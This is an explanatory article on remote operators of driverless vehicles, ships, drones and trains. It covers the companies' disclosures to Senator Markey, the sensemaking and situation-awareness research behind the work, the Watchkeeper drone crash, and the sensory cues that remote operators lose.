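# Sensemaking and Meaningful Human Control in the Remote Operation of Autonomous Transport

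## Who operates driverless vehicles from a distance, and how

In remote operation, a person outside a vehicle monitors, advises or steers it. The vehicle can be a robotaxi, truck, ship, drone or train, and the person can be across town or on another continent. Every company that runs self-driving cars in the United States relies on such people, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from an investigation by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Job titles vary (Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls them tacticians), but "remote operator" covers them all. They work in remote operation centres, rooms of desks and screens that the shipping industry calls shore control centres.

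Psychologists and engineers study how remote operators understand a scene they perceive only through cameras and data, a process they call sensemaking. Philosophers and lawyers ask when those operators have meaningful human control, which means roughly that the vehicle's behaviour responds to human reasons and that someone who understands the system can be held responsible for what it does. The answers to both questions depend on what the operator is allowed to do.

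### Monitoring, assisting and driving

In remote monitoring, the automation does all of the driving while an operator watches one or more vehicles from a distance and steps in only when needed. Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains in Western Australia run this way, with no driver aboard and staff following them on screens in Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away. The Texas trucking company Bot Auto watches its driverless trucks from a "mission control". Its staff confirm a truck's status, switch on its hazard lights or help to shut it down when a police officer asks, according to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*.

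Companies also oversee ships and drones from remote centres. In Horten, Norway, the company Massterly monitors the *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered container ship that has carried fertiliser along the Norwegian coast since 2022. The ship entered service with a crew aboard, which its owner planned to withdraw in stages. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, delivers small parcels from shop car parks around Dallas and in other American cities. Its drones fly their routes and lower packages on a tether without anyone steering them manually. A pilot in a remote centre oversees several drones at once and can order one to turn back or land.

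In remote assistance, the operator gives a vehicle information or advice, usually because its software has sent a request, and the automation keeps driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes from the term any immediate safety-critical intervention and the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-by-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to hazards. Aurora (2026), which builds driverless trucks, compares its staff in this role to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. When a truck meets an unusual road closure, it sends a request, a person suggests what to do, and the truck follows the suggestion only if and when it can do so safely. Other examples of remote assistance are a shore operator approving a detour proposed by a ship's navigation software, a drone pilot picking a new landing spot, and a metro controller checking the platform cameras before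 releasing a train that stopped on an alarm.

In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates or brakes in real time. BSI adds that a remote driver must also spot and respond to hazards, and has the authority to overrule the automation. Tesla allows remote driving of its robotaxis under tight limits. Captains at a centre in Antwerp steer inland barges on Belgian and Dutch waterways for the company Seafar, and crews in Nevada fly American Reaper drones over other continents. Remote driving of trains is mostly still at the trial stage. In 2019, for example, the French railway SNCF ran a locomotive on the national network with its driver in a control room.

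The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving matters to the industry. SAE International, the engineering body whose terms most regulators borrow, does not count remote driving as automated driving, as Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) explains. On this view, a car that somebody drives from a desk still has a human driver. A company that wants to call its service autonomous therefore has good reason to show that its remote staff only advise.

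### Levels, grades and the minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for remote operation. At Level 2, the car steers and adjusts its speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task under set conditions, and a person must take over when it prompts them. Within its limits of place, weather and speed, a Level 4 system must also deal with its own failures, without relying on a person to take over. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles.

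Railways use a separate scale, the grades of automation (GoA). In GoA1, a driver runs the train while a protection system brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a red signal. In GoA2, the train drives itself between stations, with a driver in the cab to start it and handle problems. GoA3 trains have an attendant aboard but no driver at the front. GoA4 trains need no staff aboard, so when something goes wrong, the first person to deal with it is in the control room.

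A Level 4 vehicle handles its own failures. When it cannot safely continue, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. According to AVSC (2023), an American industry consortium, the system does this when circumstances exceed what its designers provided for, and it can also request help from a person. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, a car that a remote operator cannot help stays where it is until field staff arrive.

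A "minimal risk" stop can still be dangerous, depending on where the vehicle makes it. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has built a special tool for moving a car that has halted in a lane of a high-speed road. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, says she expects robotaxis in Washington to freeze in front of motorcades, protests and security cordons and to cause traffic jams "unlike anything we've ever seen". This is a forecast, since Waymo has so far tested there only with a trained person behind the wheel.

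### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Until 2026, outsiders knew little about how robotaxi companies staff this work. On 3 February, Senator Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told him at a Senate hearing, in response to his questions, that some of the company's remote operators work overseas. The companies replied in writing between mid-February and late March. The table shows what they disclosed about their remote operators' locations, permitted actions and hours.

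| Company | Where its remote operators work | May they steer the vehicle? | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | No | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | No figure |
| Nuro | United States, cities not named | No | No figure |
| Tesla | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours at the desk |
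| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States, several centres | No | No figure |

Waymo gave the fullest account. About 70 remote operators, including the company's emergency specialists, are on duty worldwide at any given time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet then numbered just over 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per operator. The ratio may have changed since, because the fleet had passed 3,800 by September, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, while Waymo's latest staffing figure is from February.

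Waymo's letter describes a pool of remote operators who do not watch particular cars. When a car's software sends a request, the system matches it with a free operator certified for that type of request, who answers within seconds and then returns to the pool. The jobs range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the suggestion. Zoox describes a somewhat different set-up, in which staff monitor the fleet as well as answering requests, and can see what a car detects and plans to do.

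About half of Waymo's remote operators work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and good English, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. An Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, does the harder work of responding to collisions, talking to police and riders, and arranging towing. Only this team may use the recovery tool, which prompts a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

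Markey objects to the overseas staff because of the licences, the distance and the foreign legal setting. Cummings worries more about who gets to watch live footage of the capital. Waymo's spokesman told Colorado Politics that the car stays in control and can refuse unsafe guidance. That addresses the fear of a hijacked car but not Cummings's concern. The company's letter comes closer, as it describes encrypted links, managed computers and a ban on personal devices in the room, but people abroad still see the footage.

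Of the seven companies, only Tesla permits remote driving. Its operators normally advise the car or send it small commands, such as a short nudge forward or back or a new waypoint. If everything else has failed, they may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says in its letter that it allows this because the car may be stopped somewhere awkward, and driving it out remotely is quicker than waiting for a first responder or a field technician.

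Three of these manoeuvres have ended in crashes that Tesla reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a car struck a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope while an operator was getting it out of a dead-end street. All three crashes happened below the speed cap, which limited the damage but did not prevent the operators' mistakes.

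The Houston report also shows how loosely companies can use these terms. Tesla's written account calls the person a "remote assistance operator", but the driver field in the same filing lists a remote driver. By the standard definitions, that person was driving. Waymo's recovery tool is harder to classify. A human decides that the car should move and starts the movement, but the angles and speed are fixed in advance, and Waymo does not consider this remote driving.

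### The number nobody would give

Markey asked each company how often its remote operators step in. All seven declined to say.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles need remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that a raw count of requests would mislead, because its cars ask for context even when they could confidently proceed, and resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before anyone answers. May Mobility wrote that the industry has no standard way to count interventions, so companies' figures would not be comparable, and that its own rate changes constantly as the technology improves. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Motional reported that unusual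 static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, but these shares don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

The point about raw counts is partly fair, since a car that requests help early and often may be better designed than one that never does. But Markey asked for both the number of sessions and the proportion in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude requests the car resolved alone. Waymo's only argument for withholding the second figure was competition. It said that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but nobody outside the company can check this.

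Markey's office replies that companies that sell their cars as autonomous and free of human error should tell the public how much human help they use. It presses Tesla hardest because Tesla's remote operators may drive the cars themselves. It also doubts the common assurance that the software will ignore bad advice, citing a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote operator gave it wrong information. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced at the end of March that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was drafting a bill.

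In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that frequent calls for help may hurt a company's economics but are not a safety problem in themselves. Remote assistance exists to keep vehicles moving, he says, and the vehicle remains responsible for safety. He worries instead about a car that should call for help but does not, "driving confused without realizing it". If he is right, a regulator could not tell from a low intervention rate alone whether vehicles rarely need help or fail to request it when they do.

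That makes the number a weaker measure of safety, but it is still useful, as Tesla's three crashes show. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports cover only collisions. Three crashes would be alarming if there had been thirty takeovers but not if there had been thirty thousand, and only Tesla knows the total. Markey had also asked about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter of 26 March, although two of the three crashes had already happened.

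Although the rates are uncertain, the letters show what the work generally involves. A vehicle drives most of its miles with no human input. The requests that reach a person are largely about situations the software could not resolve, such as an odd road closure, an emergency scene or a blocked lane. Some are trivial, like checking for a dirty cabin, but those that affect safety tend to be difficult because the software handles the easier cases itself. In a pool of operators like Waymo's, the person who receives the request has not followed the trip. A driver in the seat could draw on the last ten minutes of road, the feel of the brakes and the sound of the street, while the remote operator has some camera views and a few seconds.

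## How an operator makes sense of a situation

Sensemaking is how a remote operator interprets cues, alone and with others, to understand a situation well enough to act. Most ideas about sensemaking come from studies of organisations, fire crews and cockpits, done well before anyone supervised a robotaxi.

### Weick and the plausible account

Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, made the idea of sensemaking prominent in the 1990s. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes how people turn their circumstances into a situation that they can put into words and act on. *Sensemaking in Critical Situations and in Relation to Resilience* (Kilskar, Danielsen and Johnsen) lists seven properties that Weick attributed to the process. People interpret events according to who they think they are. They look back at what has already happened,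 they do this with other people, and they never quite stop. They work from a few of the many cues available, and their own actions change the surroundings they are trying to understand. They look for a plausible account, even if it is not accurate.

A remote operator might understand a situation only in retrospect, for example by suggesting a path, seeing the car reject it, and then realising that the obstacle is longer than it looked. Sensemaking is also social, because operators treat a colleague's remark or a radio call as evidence, so one person's mistake can spread to the whole room. An operator with only a few seconds cannot check everything, and a plausible account is usually enough to choose an action, but the operator can feel just as sure of that account when it is wrong.

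Weick's best-known example is the Mann Gulch wildfire, which killed 13 firefighters in Montana in 1949. The crew were smokejumpers, who parachute in to fight remote fires. They expected to have the fire under control by the next morning, and kept expecting this as signs to the contrary mounted. Weick argued that roles then became unclear, panic spread and the crew stopped working as a group. Kilskar and colleagues describe something similar in research on the 2009 blowout at the Montara oil well off Australia, where staff believed they were working safely and this belief shaped which cues they noticed.

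Their review also includes a success, an incident at a nuclear power plant in which control room operators worked out what was going on although they lacked relevant data, procedures and training. The researchers who investigated it credited the practical competence the operators had built up in everyday work. Experience shaped what people noticed in all of these cases, so relying on it cannot fully explain what went wrong at Mann Gulch or Montara.

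Some researchers think Weick's account focuses too much on looking back. In Johnsen and Porathe's essay collection *Sensemaking in Safety Critical and Complex Situations* (2021), T. E. Evjemo examines the 2018 collision between the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* and an oil tanker, which happened in waters that a shipping control centre was monitoring. Investigators named a misunderstanding aboard the frigate as the root cause. Evjemo treats the sensemaking of everyone involved as mainly forward-looking and concentrates on what they expected to happen. This seems right for remote operation too, because anyone supervising a moving vehicle has to think about where it will be in ten seconds.

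### The data/frame model

In 2006, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced a theory that gives expectations a larger role. Its main claim, as summarized in Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, is that people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. Data are the signals that reach a person. A frame is the person's current explanation of what is going on, which they use to decide which signals are relevant and what to look for next.

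An invented case shows the moves. A robotaxi has stopped behind a white van and asks a remote operator whether it may go round.

- **A cue suggests a frame.** The van's hazard lights are flashing, so the operator takes it for a delivery van.
- **The operator uses the frame to search for data.** They look for an open rear door, a driver carrying parcels and enough room to pass. They pay little attention to the people on the pavement, who have nothing to do with a delivery.
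- **Something does not fit.** Two people are standing in the road in front of the van, looking down. The operator now has a reason to question the frame, or to question the data, since the picture may be poor or a few seconds old.
- **The operator may keep the frame** by explaining the oddity away. Perhaps the two are waiting to cross.
- **The operator may elaborate it.** The van is still making a delivery, but the driver has dropped something and a customer is helping to pick it up.
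- **The operator may replace it.** The van has hit somebody. The operator now looks for an injured person and an ambulance, and no longer considers advising the car to squeeze past.

People do not make these moves in a fixed order, and they may question a frame several times or never. If the operator in the example keeps the delivery frame for too long, they will give the car a wrong answer, much as a Waymo car once received wrong information about a stopped school bus.

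It is often sensible for an operator to keep a frame and explain an oddity away, because sensors do fail and people do stand in the road for no particular reason. An operator who built a new frame at every odd reading would never answer a request, and the new frame would not necessarily be better than the old one. Researchers can use the theory to describe how people respond to surprise, but not to predict which response will turn out to be right.

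### Situation awareness

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms more often speak of situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of a situation at a given moment. The standard account, from a 1995 paper by the American human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the relevant elements of the scene. At level 2, they understand what those elements together mean for their goals. At level 3, they project what will happen in the near future.

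For example, an operator on shore may be monitoring an uncrewed ship. At level 1, the operator sees another vessel to starboard and reads its course and speed. At level 2, they understand that the courses cross and that their own ship has to give way. At level 3, they foresee that the vessels will pass dangerously close in eight minutes if neither turns. The operator can fail at any level. They may not see the other vessel, see it but misjudge which ship must give way, or understand the rule but misjudge how much time is left.

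Endsley distinguishes this knowledge, a state she calls situation awareness, from the process of acquiring it, which she calls situation assessment. A researcher can measure the state by freezing a simulator, blanking the screens and asking the operator where the other ship is and what it will do. To study the process, the researcher has to find out how the operator reached those answers, including what they looked at, in what order, and what they ignored. Two operators may give identical answers even though one recognised the situation at a glance and the other worked it out by elimination. Answers that are correct at the freeze can also be out of date five seconds later.

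Not everyone separates the state of awareness from the process of achieving it. In 1995, Kip Smith and Peter Hancock argued that awareness is neither purely a state nor purely a process. What people already know determines where they look, and what they see there changes what they know, so describing their knowledge at a single moment leaves out the activity that makes them aware. Klein, Moon and Hoffman accepted the separation in 2006, using "situation awareness" for the state and "sensemaking" for the process. Endsley replied in 2015 that sensemaking covers only part of the process, the deliberate effort to explain puzzling data, which is directed mostly at past events. She pointed out that skilled operators usually recognise a situation without that effort and are already thinking about what comes next.

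Endsley's separation seems worth keeping for measurement, because an experimenter needs something definite to score. It is less helpful for explaining accidents. An investigator who writes that a crew "lost situation awareness" has reported that the crew was wrong about the situation, but not why. R. S. Bridger also critically examines this use of the term in a chapter of Johnsen and Porathe's collection.

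In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues follow Kilskar and colleagues in defining sensemaking as "a continuous process of interpreting cues to establish situational awareness in a social context". On this view, sensemaking produces situational awareness, and other people take part in the process.

The definition used here is one of several. Kilskar and colleagues reviewed 40 publications and found no agreed meaning of sensemaking; eight of the publications describe it as a process that creates situational awareness. They also quote a definition from an earlier review of the field, in which the process begins when something violates a person's expectations. Defining sensemaking as "continuous" suits remote monitoring better, because the vehicle can be doing something unexpected while the screen looks normal. An operator who notices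 nothing odd may then be in trouble, but under the earlier review's definition would not be making sense of anything.

### The perceptual cycle

The idea behind Smith and Hancock's objection is the perceptual cycle, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976. The cycle has three parts: schema, action and world. A schema is a mental template built from past experience, such as a pilot's general idea of how a crosswind landing goes. (A frame is the explanation of one situation, and people often build it from a schema.) Information from the world triggers a schema, which the person uses to decide what to do and where to look. Their action brings new information, and the cycle starts again. It may repeat many times a minute.

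People can sometimes act on information without having to interpret it first. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, give the example of a pilot working through a checklist, who goes straight from the printed item to the action.

Researchers have used the cycle to analyse the Kegworth air crash, the Ladbroke Grove rail crash and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. They want to know why an action that looks foolish afterwards made sense to the person at the time. Lynch and colleagues applied it to a drone accident to learn about uncrewed ships, which also depend on people in a control room with video and instruments. They had reason to look at decisions in particular, because a review of 68 American military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014 had classed 38% of the causal factors as unsafe acts, and 53% of those as errors of judgement and decision.

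### The Watchkeeper crash

On 13 June 2018, trainee captains were flying a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, from West Wales Airport. Pilot 1 monitored the aircraft's systems and pilot 2 concentrated on the reconnaissance task. An instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping the flight log were behind them, so the small control station held five people instead of the three the pilots were used to.

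A Watchkeeper's landing system lands the aircraft automatically and shows each stage on a display. If the system does not detect ground contact within a set time, the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away for another attempt. A pilot can also abort the landing manually.

Gusts across the runway had reached 15 knots, so pilot 1 decided to land early and told pilot 2 there would be no intentional manual aborts. Both pilots therefore expected the automation to complete a crosswind landing. Drones had wandered off the centreline at this airport before, and Lynch and colleagues think the crew had probably come to see this as normal. The first stages of the landing appeared on the display in the usual order, and pilot 1 read them out. Pilot 2 turned the aircraft's camera to face backwards, a standard precaution against insects and debris.

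Then the aircraft drifted to the right. Pilot 2 saw this on the video but called it out as left, possibly because the camera was facing the other way. Air traffic control reported that the aircraft had touched down further along the runway than planned. Pilot 2 corrected the call to "right", and the controllers confirmed it. The video now showed grass that did not seem to be moving. The crew concluded that the aircraft had landed and run off the runway.

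The pilots were nearly right for a moment, because the aircraft had touched the ground. But the landing system had not detected the contact, so it aborted the landing and the aircraft began to climb. An alert appeared on the display, but nobody saw it. It was not very prominent, and the pilots were watching the video. The table follows Lynch and colleagues' timeline of the last nine seconds.

| Seconds before the engine cut | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew noticed or did |
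|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the centreline | Saw the drift on the video |
| 6 | Aborting the landing automatically | Missed the alert on the display |
| 2 | Already carrying out its own abort | Pilot 1 pressed the manual abort and got no response |
| 0 | Flying at about 40 feet | Pilot 1 cut the engine |

(In one passage the paper puts the manual abort two seconds after the automatic one, but the other times only add up if the gap was four.)

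The crew knew from earlier landing trials that a Watchkeeper loses speed much faster on grass than on a runway, and they believed they had to cut the engine quickly. The spare pilot, who was behind the pilots, said "engine cut", but they could not tell who had spoken. Pilot 1 pressed the button twice. According to a Forces News report on the official investigation, the drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing place.

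Engineers call this a mode error. The pilots believed the aircraft was rolling after a landing, but it was in a different mode. If the drone had been on the grass, pressing the engine button would have been a reasonable way to stop it.

Lynch and colleagues drew a second cycle to show what should have happened. As before, the controllers' message leads the crew to believe that the aircraft has landed. This time the pilots use that belief to predict that the display will show "ground contact" and then "free roll". When they look, they find an alert about an aborted landing instead. The climb rate, altitude and flight mode all confirm that the aircraft is going round for another attempt, so they leave the engine running.

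The real crew and the imagined crew begin with the same frame, but the real crew kept watching the video, where everything seemed to fit, while the imagined crew checks the one screen that could prove the frame wrong. The video of the grass was hard to ignore, even though the Watchkeeper's designers had included the camera for reconnaissance and never meant pilots to base landing decisions on it.

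Lynch and colleagues do not blame the pilots for this. The crew had never seen a drone leave the runway. The simulator could produce only about 71 emergencies, although the system had 760 possible failures and alerts. It also could not combine a missed ground contact, a runway departure and a video picture. The pilots knew too little about the landing system to expect an automatic abort. It was also unclear who was in command, because the instructor had told pilot 1 to lead the flight but was still in the room.

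### What a reconstruction cannot prove

The explanation is convincing, but nobody recorded what the crew were thinking. The research team sorted the contents of the official accident report into schema, world and action, then discussed the result with four specialists in uncrewed systems. They acknowledge that they had to infer the schemas, writing that the crew's briefing "may have" covered earlier drifting at the airport and that the controllers' message "may have" triggered the idea of a completed landing. Anything missing from the report is probably missing from the cycle too. The researchers cite earlier work with helicopter pilots as evidence that the method is valid and reliable when repeated, but two analysts can sort the same report in the same way and both be wrong about what a pilot was thinking.

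They also warn of hindsight bias. The pilots saw the video as their best evidence about an aircraft on the grass, but an analyst who already knows that the alert mattered will naturally describe the video as a distraction.

The "should have happened" cycle is even harder to support, because it concerns something that did not happen. The pilots might have seen the alert and kept the engine running, or, with six seconds left, they might have taken it for a fault because controllers had just told them the aircraft was down. It is also impossible to tell from a single crash how many crews watched the same video with the same expectations and landed safely. A simulator experiment could settle some of this by giving one group of pilots a louder or larger alert and comparing what the groups do.

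Thales, which supplied the Watchkeeper, helped to fund the study, and three of the five authors list Thales as an affiliation. The paper shows no obvious bias towards the company, since it repeats the official finding that the display's design contributed to the crash. It also acknowledges that the comparison with ships has limits. Ships move more slowly and only in two dimensions, so a shore operator will usually have more than six seconds. But a heavy ship takes a long time to turn or stop, so its operator has to decide earlier.

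### Interviews with operators of uncrewed vessels

Three years later, Lynch (2025) interviewed 11 people in the maritime business about such decisions for *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. Seven had operated uncrewed vessels, and the other four knew them from development, trials or certification. Lynch described the same imaginary mission to each participant, in which an uncrewed vessel surveys a stretch of coast in parallel strips while an operator supervises it from a remote operation centre. The questions followed Neisser's cycle, covering participants' past experience, the actions they would likely take and the information they would use. Lynch then sorted the answers into the same three categories.

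Information from the world accounted for 53% of the references, actions for 32% and schemas for 15%. The most frequent topic was what the displays show, with 105 references, followed by equipment and documents with 86 and monitoring of the vessel's systems with 74. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers agreed on 68% of them at first and 80% after discussing their differences.

These figures may understate the role of experience. Lynch notes that schemas often work unconsciously, so people struggle to describe them, and earlier studies with the same method also found few references to them. The questions may also have biased the result. About half of those on actions asked what the participant would look at or what information they would use, which invites answers about the world.

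The individual answers are more informative than the totals, and several match the moves in Klein's model. One operator described expecting a swell of 0.1 metres, then seeing on the camera that the boat was rolling heavily. The forecast was plainly wrong, and the operator started to think about the vessel's limits. Another participant, explaining how to diagnose a boat that is going too slowly, would check the wind, current and weather first, and suspect a fault on board if they were as expected. A third would use the port's list of ship movements to predict which vessels should be nearby, and then look for them. This is close to what Lynch and colleagues wished the Watchkeeper pilots had done with their display.

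Participants had also seen people explain warnings away. One described alarms that nobody checks any more because they go off all the time: "It's always like that. It's fine." The operator may well be right that the sensor is at fault, and may have been right many times before, but if nobody checks the engine, a real problem could go unnoticed.

Operators can also learn from the automation's behaviour. One participant had dealt with fishermen in canoes that had no radar reflectors or AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their positions. The canoes were almost invisible among the white-capped waves. The team noticed them more by watching "the path of the vessel" than through the camera, apparently because the vessel's changes of course showed that something was in the way. The same participant kept well clear of yachts off Dominica, unsure how their crews would react to a vessel with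 nobody on board.

The interviews record what seven operators in a young industry remember or think they would do. Six had between 180 and 600 hours of experience each, and the seventh reported 50,000. Because the mission was imaginary and mostly uneventful, the interviews provide little evidence about decisions under pressure like those the Watchkeeper crew faced. Lynch suggests asking operators to think aloud during a real or simulated mission, so that researchers can follow their reasoning before anyone knows the outcome.

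## What the control room cannot see, hear or feel

A driver can feel the brakes engage, hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view, and lean forward to see past a parked van. A remote operator has only what the vehicle's cameras, microphones and instruments pick up, and receives it slightly late. Each missing cue makes a particular judgement harder, although researchers have tested the effects of losing some cues far more thoroughly than others.

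### Motion, vibration and sound

People judge speed and braking partly by feel. Drivers feel the seat belt tighten when they brake hard, and they can detect a rough or slippery surface from vibration in the seat and wheel. A remote driver usually has to infer all of this from video and a speedometer.

The best evidence from real streets comes from Las Vegas, where the company Vay runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied 25 trainees who drove 14,292 km from a control station while a safety driver sat in the car, ready to override them. The safety drivers intervened 183 times, or once every 78 km, not counting interventions caused by technical failures or other people's bad driving. Beginners in particular braked late for signs and reacted late to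 other road users. Most of the errors were minor, such as rolling past a stop sign, and only two carried a significant chance of damaging the car.

In a second dataset, covering 20 drivers and 2,644 km, the same researchers found 558 episodes of harsh braking. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or a red light, the car had been going faster than 12 mph in 89% of cases. Of 19 remote drivers who filled in a questionnaire, 11 said braking was a challenge. The difficulties came mainly from limited physical feedback and from having to judge distance and speed on a screen. One driver wrote that "figuring out the braking pressure when coming to a stop can be difficult".

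Practice helps a good deal. Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. Experienced drivers had found visual substitutes for a sensation they no longer had. They told Hans and Adamy that they lift off the accelerator earlier than seems necessary, or line up a box on the screen with the stop line.

It is harder to say how much of the trouble the missing sensation caused, because nobody drove the same streets from the driver's seat for comparison. The car was also electric, which caused problems of its own, and one driver said it was easy to forget how quickly such cars accelerate. The routes were easy, in dry daylight with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Hans works for Vay, though the paper reports the errors openly. A fairer test would give half of the drivers a moving seat. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation*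 (2025) describes a control station that could be used for this, with a motion platform that reproduces the car's vibration and headphones that relay sound from a microphone beside the driver's seat.

Sound helps people judge speed and warns them about things outside the picture. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, noticed in a trial run that road noise probably gave viewers extra clues to a filmed car's speed. They removed the soundtrack from their main experiment because some participants might have had their speakers off. Experimenters have hardly studied smell, although a faint smell of burning can be the first sign of an electrical fault on a train or a ship.

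### Ship sense

Seafarers call this bodily knowledge "ship sense", an experienced navigator's feel for how a vessel is moving and how it will respond to wind, waves and current. It comes from the motion of the deck, the vibration of the engine and the view from the bridge. In rough seas, crews often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand so they can feel what the ship is doing.

Yemao Man, Monica Lundh, Thomas Porathe and Scott MacKinnon ran simulations of a shore control centre for MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed cargo ships, and published the results in 2015. They treat the loss of ship sense as a central problem for operators ashore. An officer aboard notices without trying that the ship has begun to roll more heavily, and may slow down or change course to ease the strain on the hull and cargo. An operator ashore needs a reason to look for the same information, and then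 has to find it on a display.

One of the operators Lynch interviewed had been in this position, and learned only from the camera that the boat was rolling heavily. Someone aboard would have felt it. Still, the shore control simulations are better evidence of what seafarers find lacking ashore than of how many more mistakes they make as a result. The participants were also seafarers, and an operator who has never worked at sea might not realise that a calm-looking display leaves anything out.

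Engineers in Trondheim have tried to restore some of the feeling of being aboard with a 225-degree display, directional sound and vibration. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that the setup "substantially improved" operators' awareness when they ran a small ferry with it, but gives no figures.

### Depth, field of view and image quality

Drivers see depth with two eyes, and when they move their heads, near objects shift against far ones. A single camera feeding a flat screen provides neither cue, so a remote operator has more difficulty judging whether a car will fit through a gap or how quickly it is closing on the vehicle in front.

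*An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) describes how operators steering a mobile robot had to mentally reconstruct a three-dimensional space from flat video. They navigated 23% faster when the system added touch cues indicating the direction of nearby obstacles. The paper suggests this was because they no longer had to keep scanning the edges of the picture and felt safe going faster in narrow corridors. That explanation rests partly on the operators' comments, and steering a robot through a corridor is very different from driving a car in traffic.

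A camera also shows only the direction it is pointing in, and the operator has to remember which direction that is. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, describes a case from a 2002 robot rescue competition. An operator turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left and forgot to turn it back. The operator then drove as though the camera faced forwards, and the robot went into the crowd. The Watchkeeper pilot who confused left and right may have made a similar mistake.

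Adding cameras does not necessarily solve this. Mutzenich tested whether a rear-view picture would help people follow a filmed drive, and found that they understood the scene less well with it. They may have been dividing their attention between two pictures. The layout may also have contributed, because in the earlier video experiment the rear view was overlaid on the left-hand corner of the forward view. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people watching 360-degree driving videos made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with a screen. A headset changes several things at once, including how a person looks around, so the result does not show which change helped.

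Poor image quality makes it harder to notice small or faint objects, such as the canoes in Lynch's interviews, and can hide a pedestrian's gesture or glance. A low frame rate also causes problems, and Jessie Chen and Jennifer Thropp's 2007 review of the research put the threshold for many tasks at about 15 frames per second. At that rate, a car doing 35 mph moves about a metre between frames. But sharper and smoother video needs more data, so on a weak mobile connection it may arrive later or freeze.

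### What people report from a video

Mutzenich and colleagues wanted to know what people take in from a road scene on a screen. The usual method, freezing a simulation and asking set questions, captures only what the researcher thought to ask about, so the team showed ten British drivers eight silent clips of motorways, A roads, country lanes and residential streets. When each clip stopped, the participants said what was happening and what they thought would happen next.

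The researchers sorted the answers into six themes about the present and four about the future. About 30% of what viewers said about the present concerned the road itself, and 21% concerned their own position, speed and decisions. Some descriptions were very detailed, down to a young woman swinging her bag as she walked past. Viewers also mixed the present with the future, for instance by describing a bend and immediately saying they would slow down for it. Mutzenich and colleagues take this as a sign that viewers build up understanding and prediction together, rather than moving through Endsley's levels one at a time.

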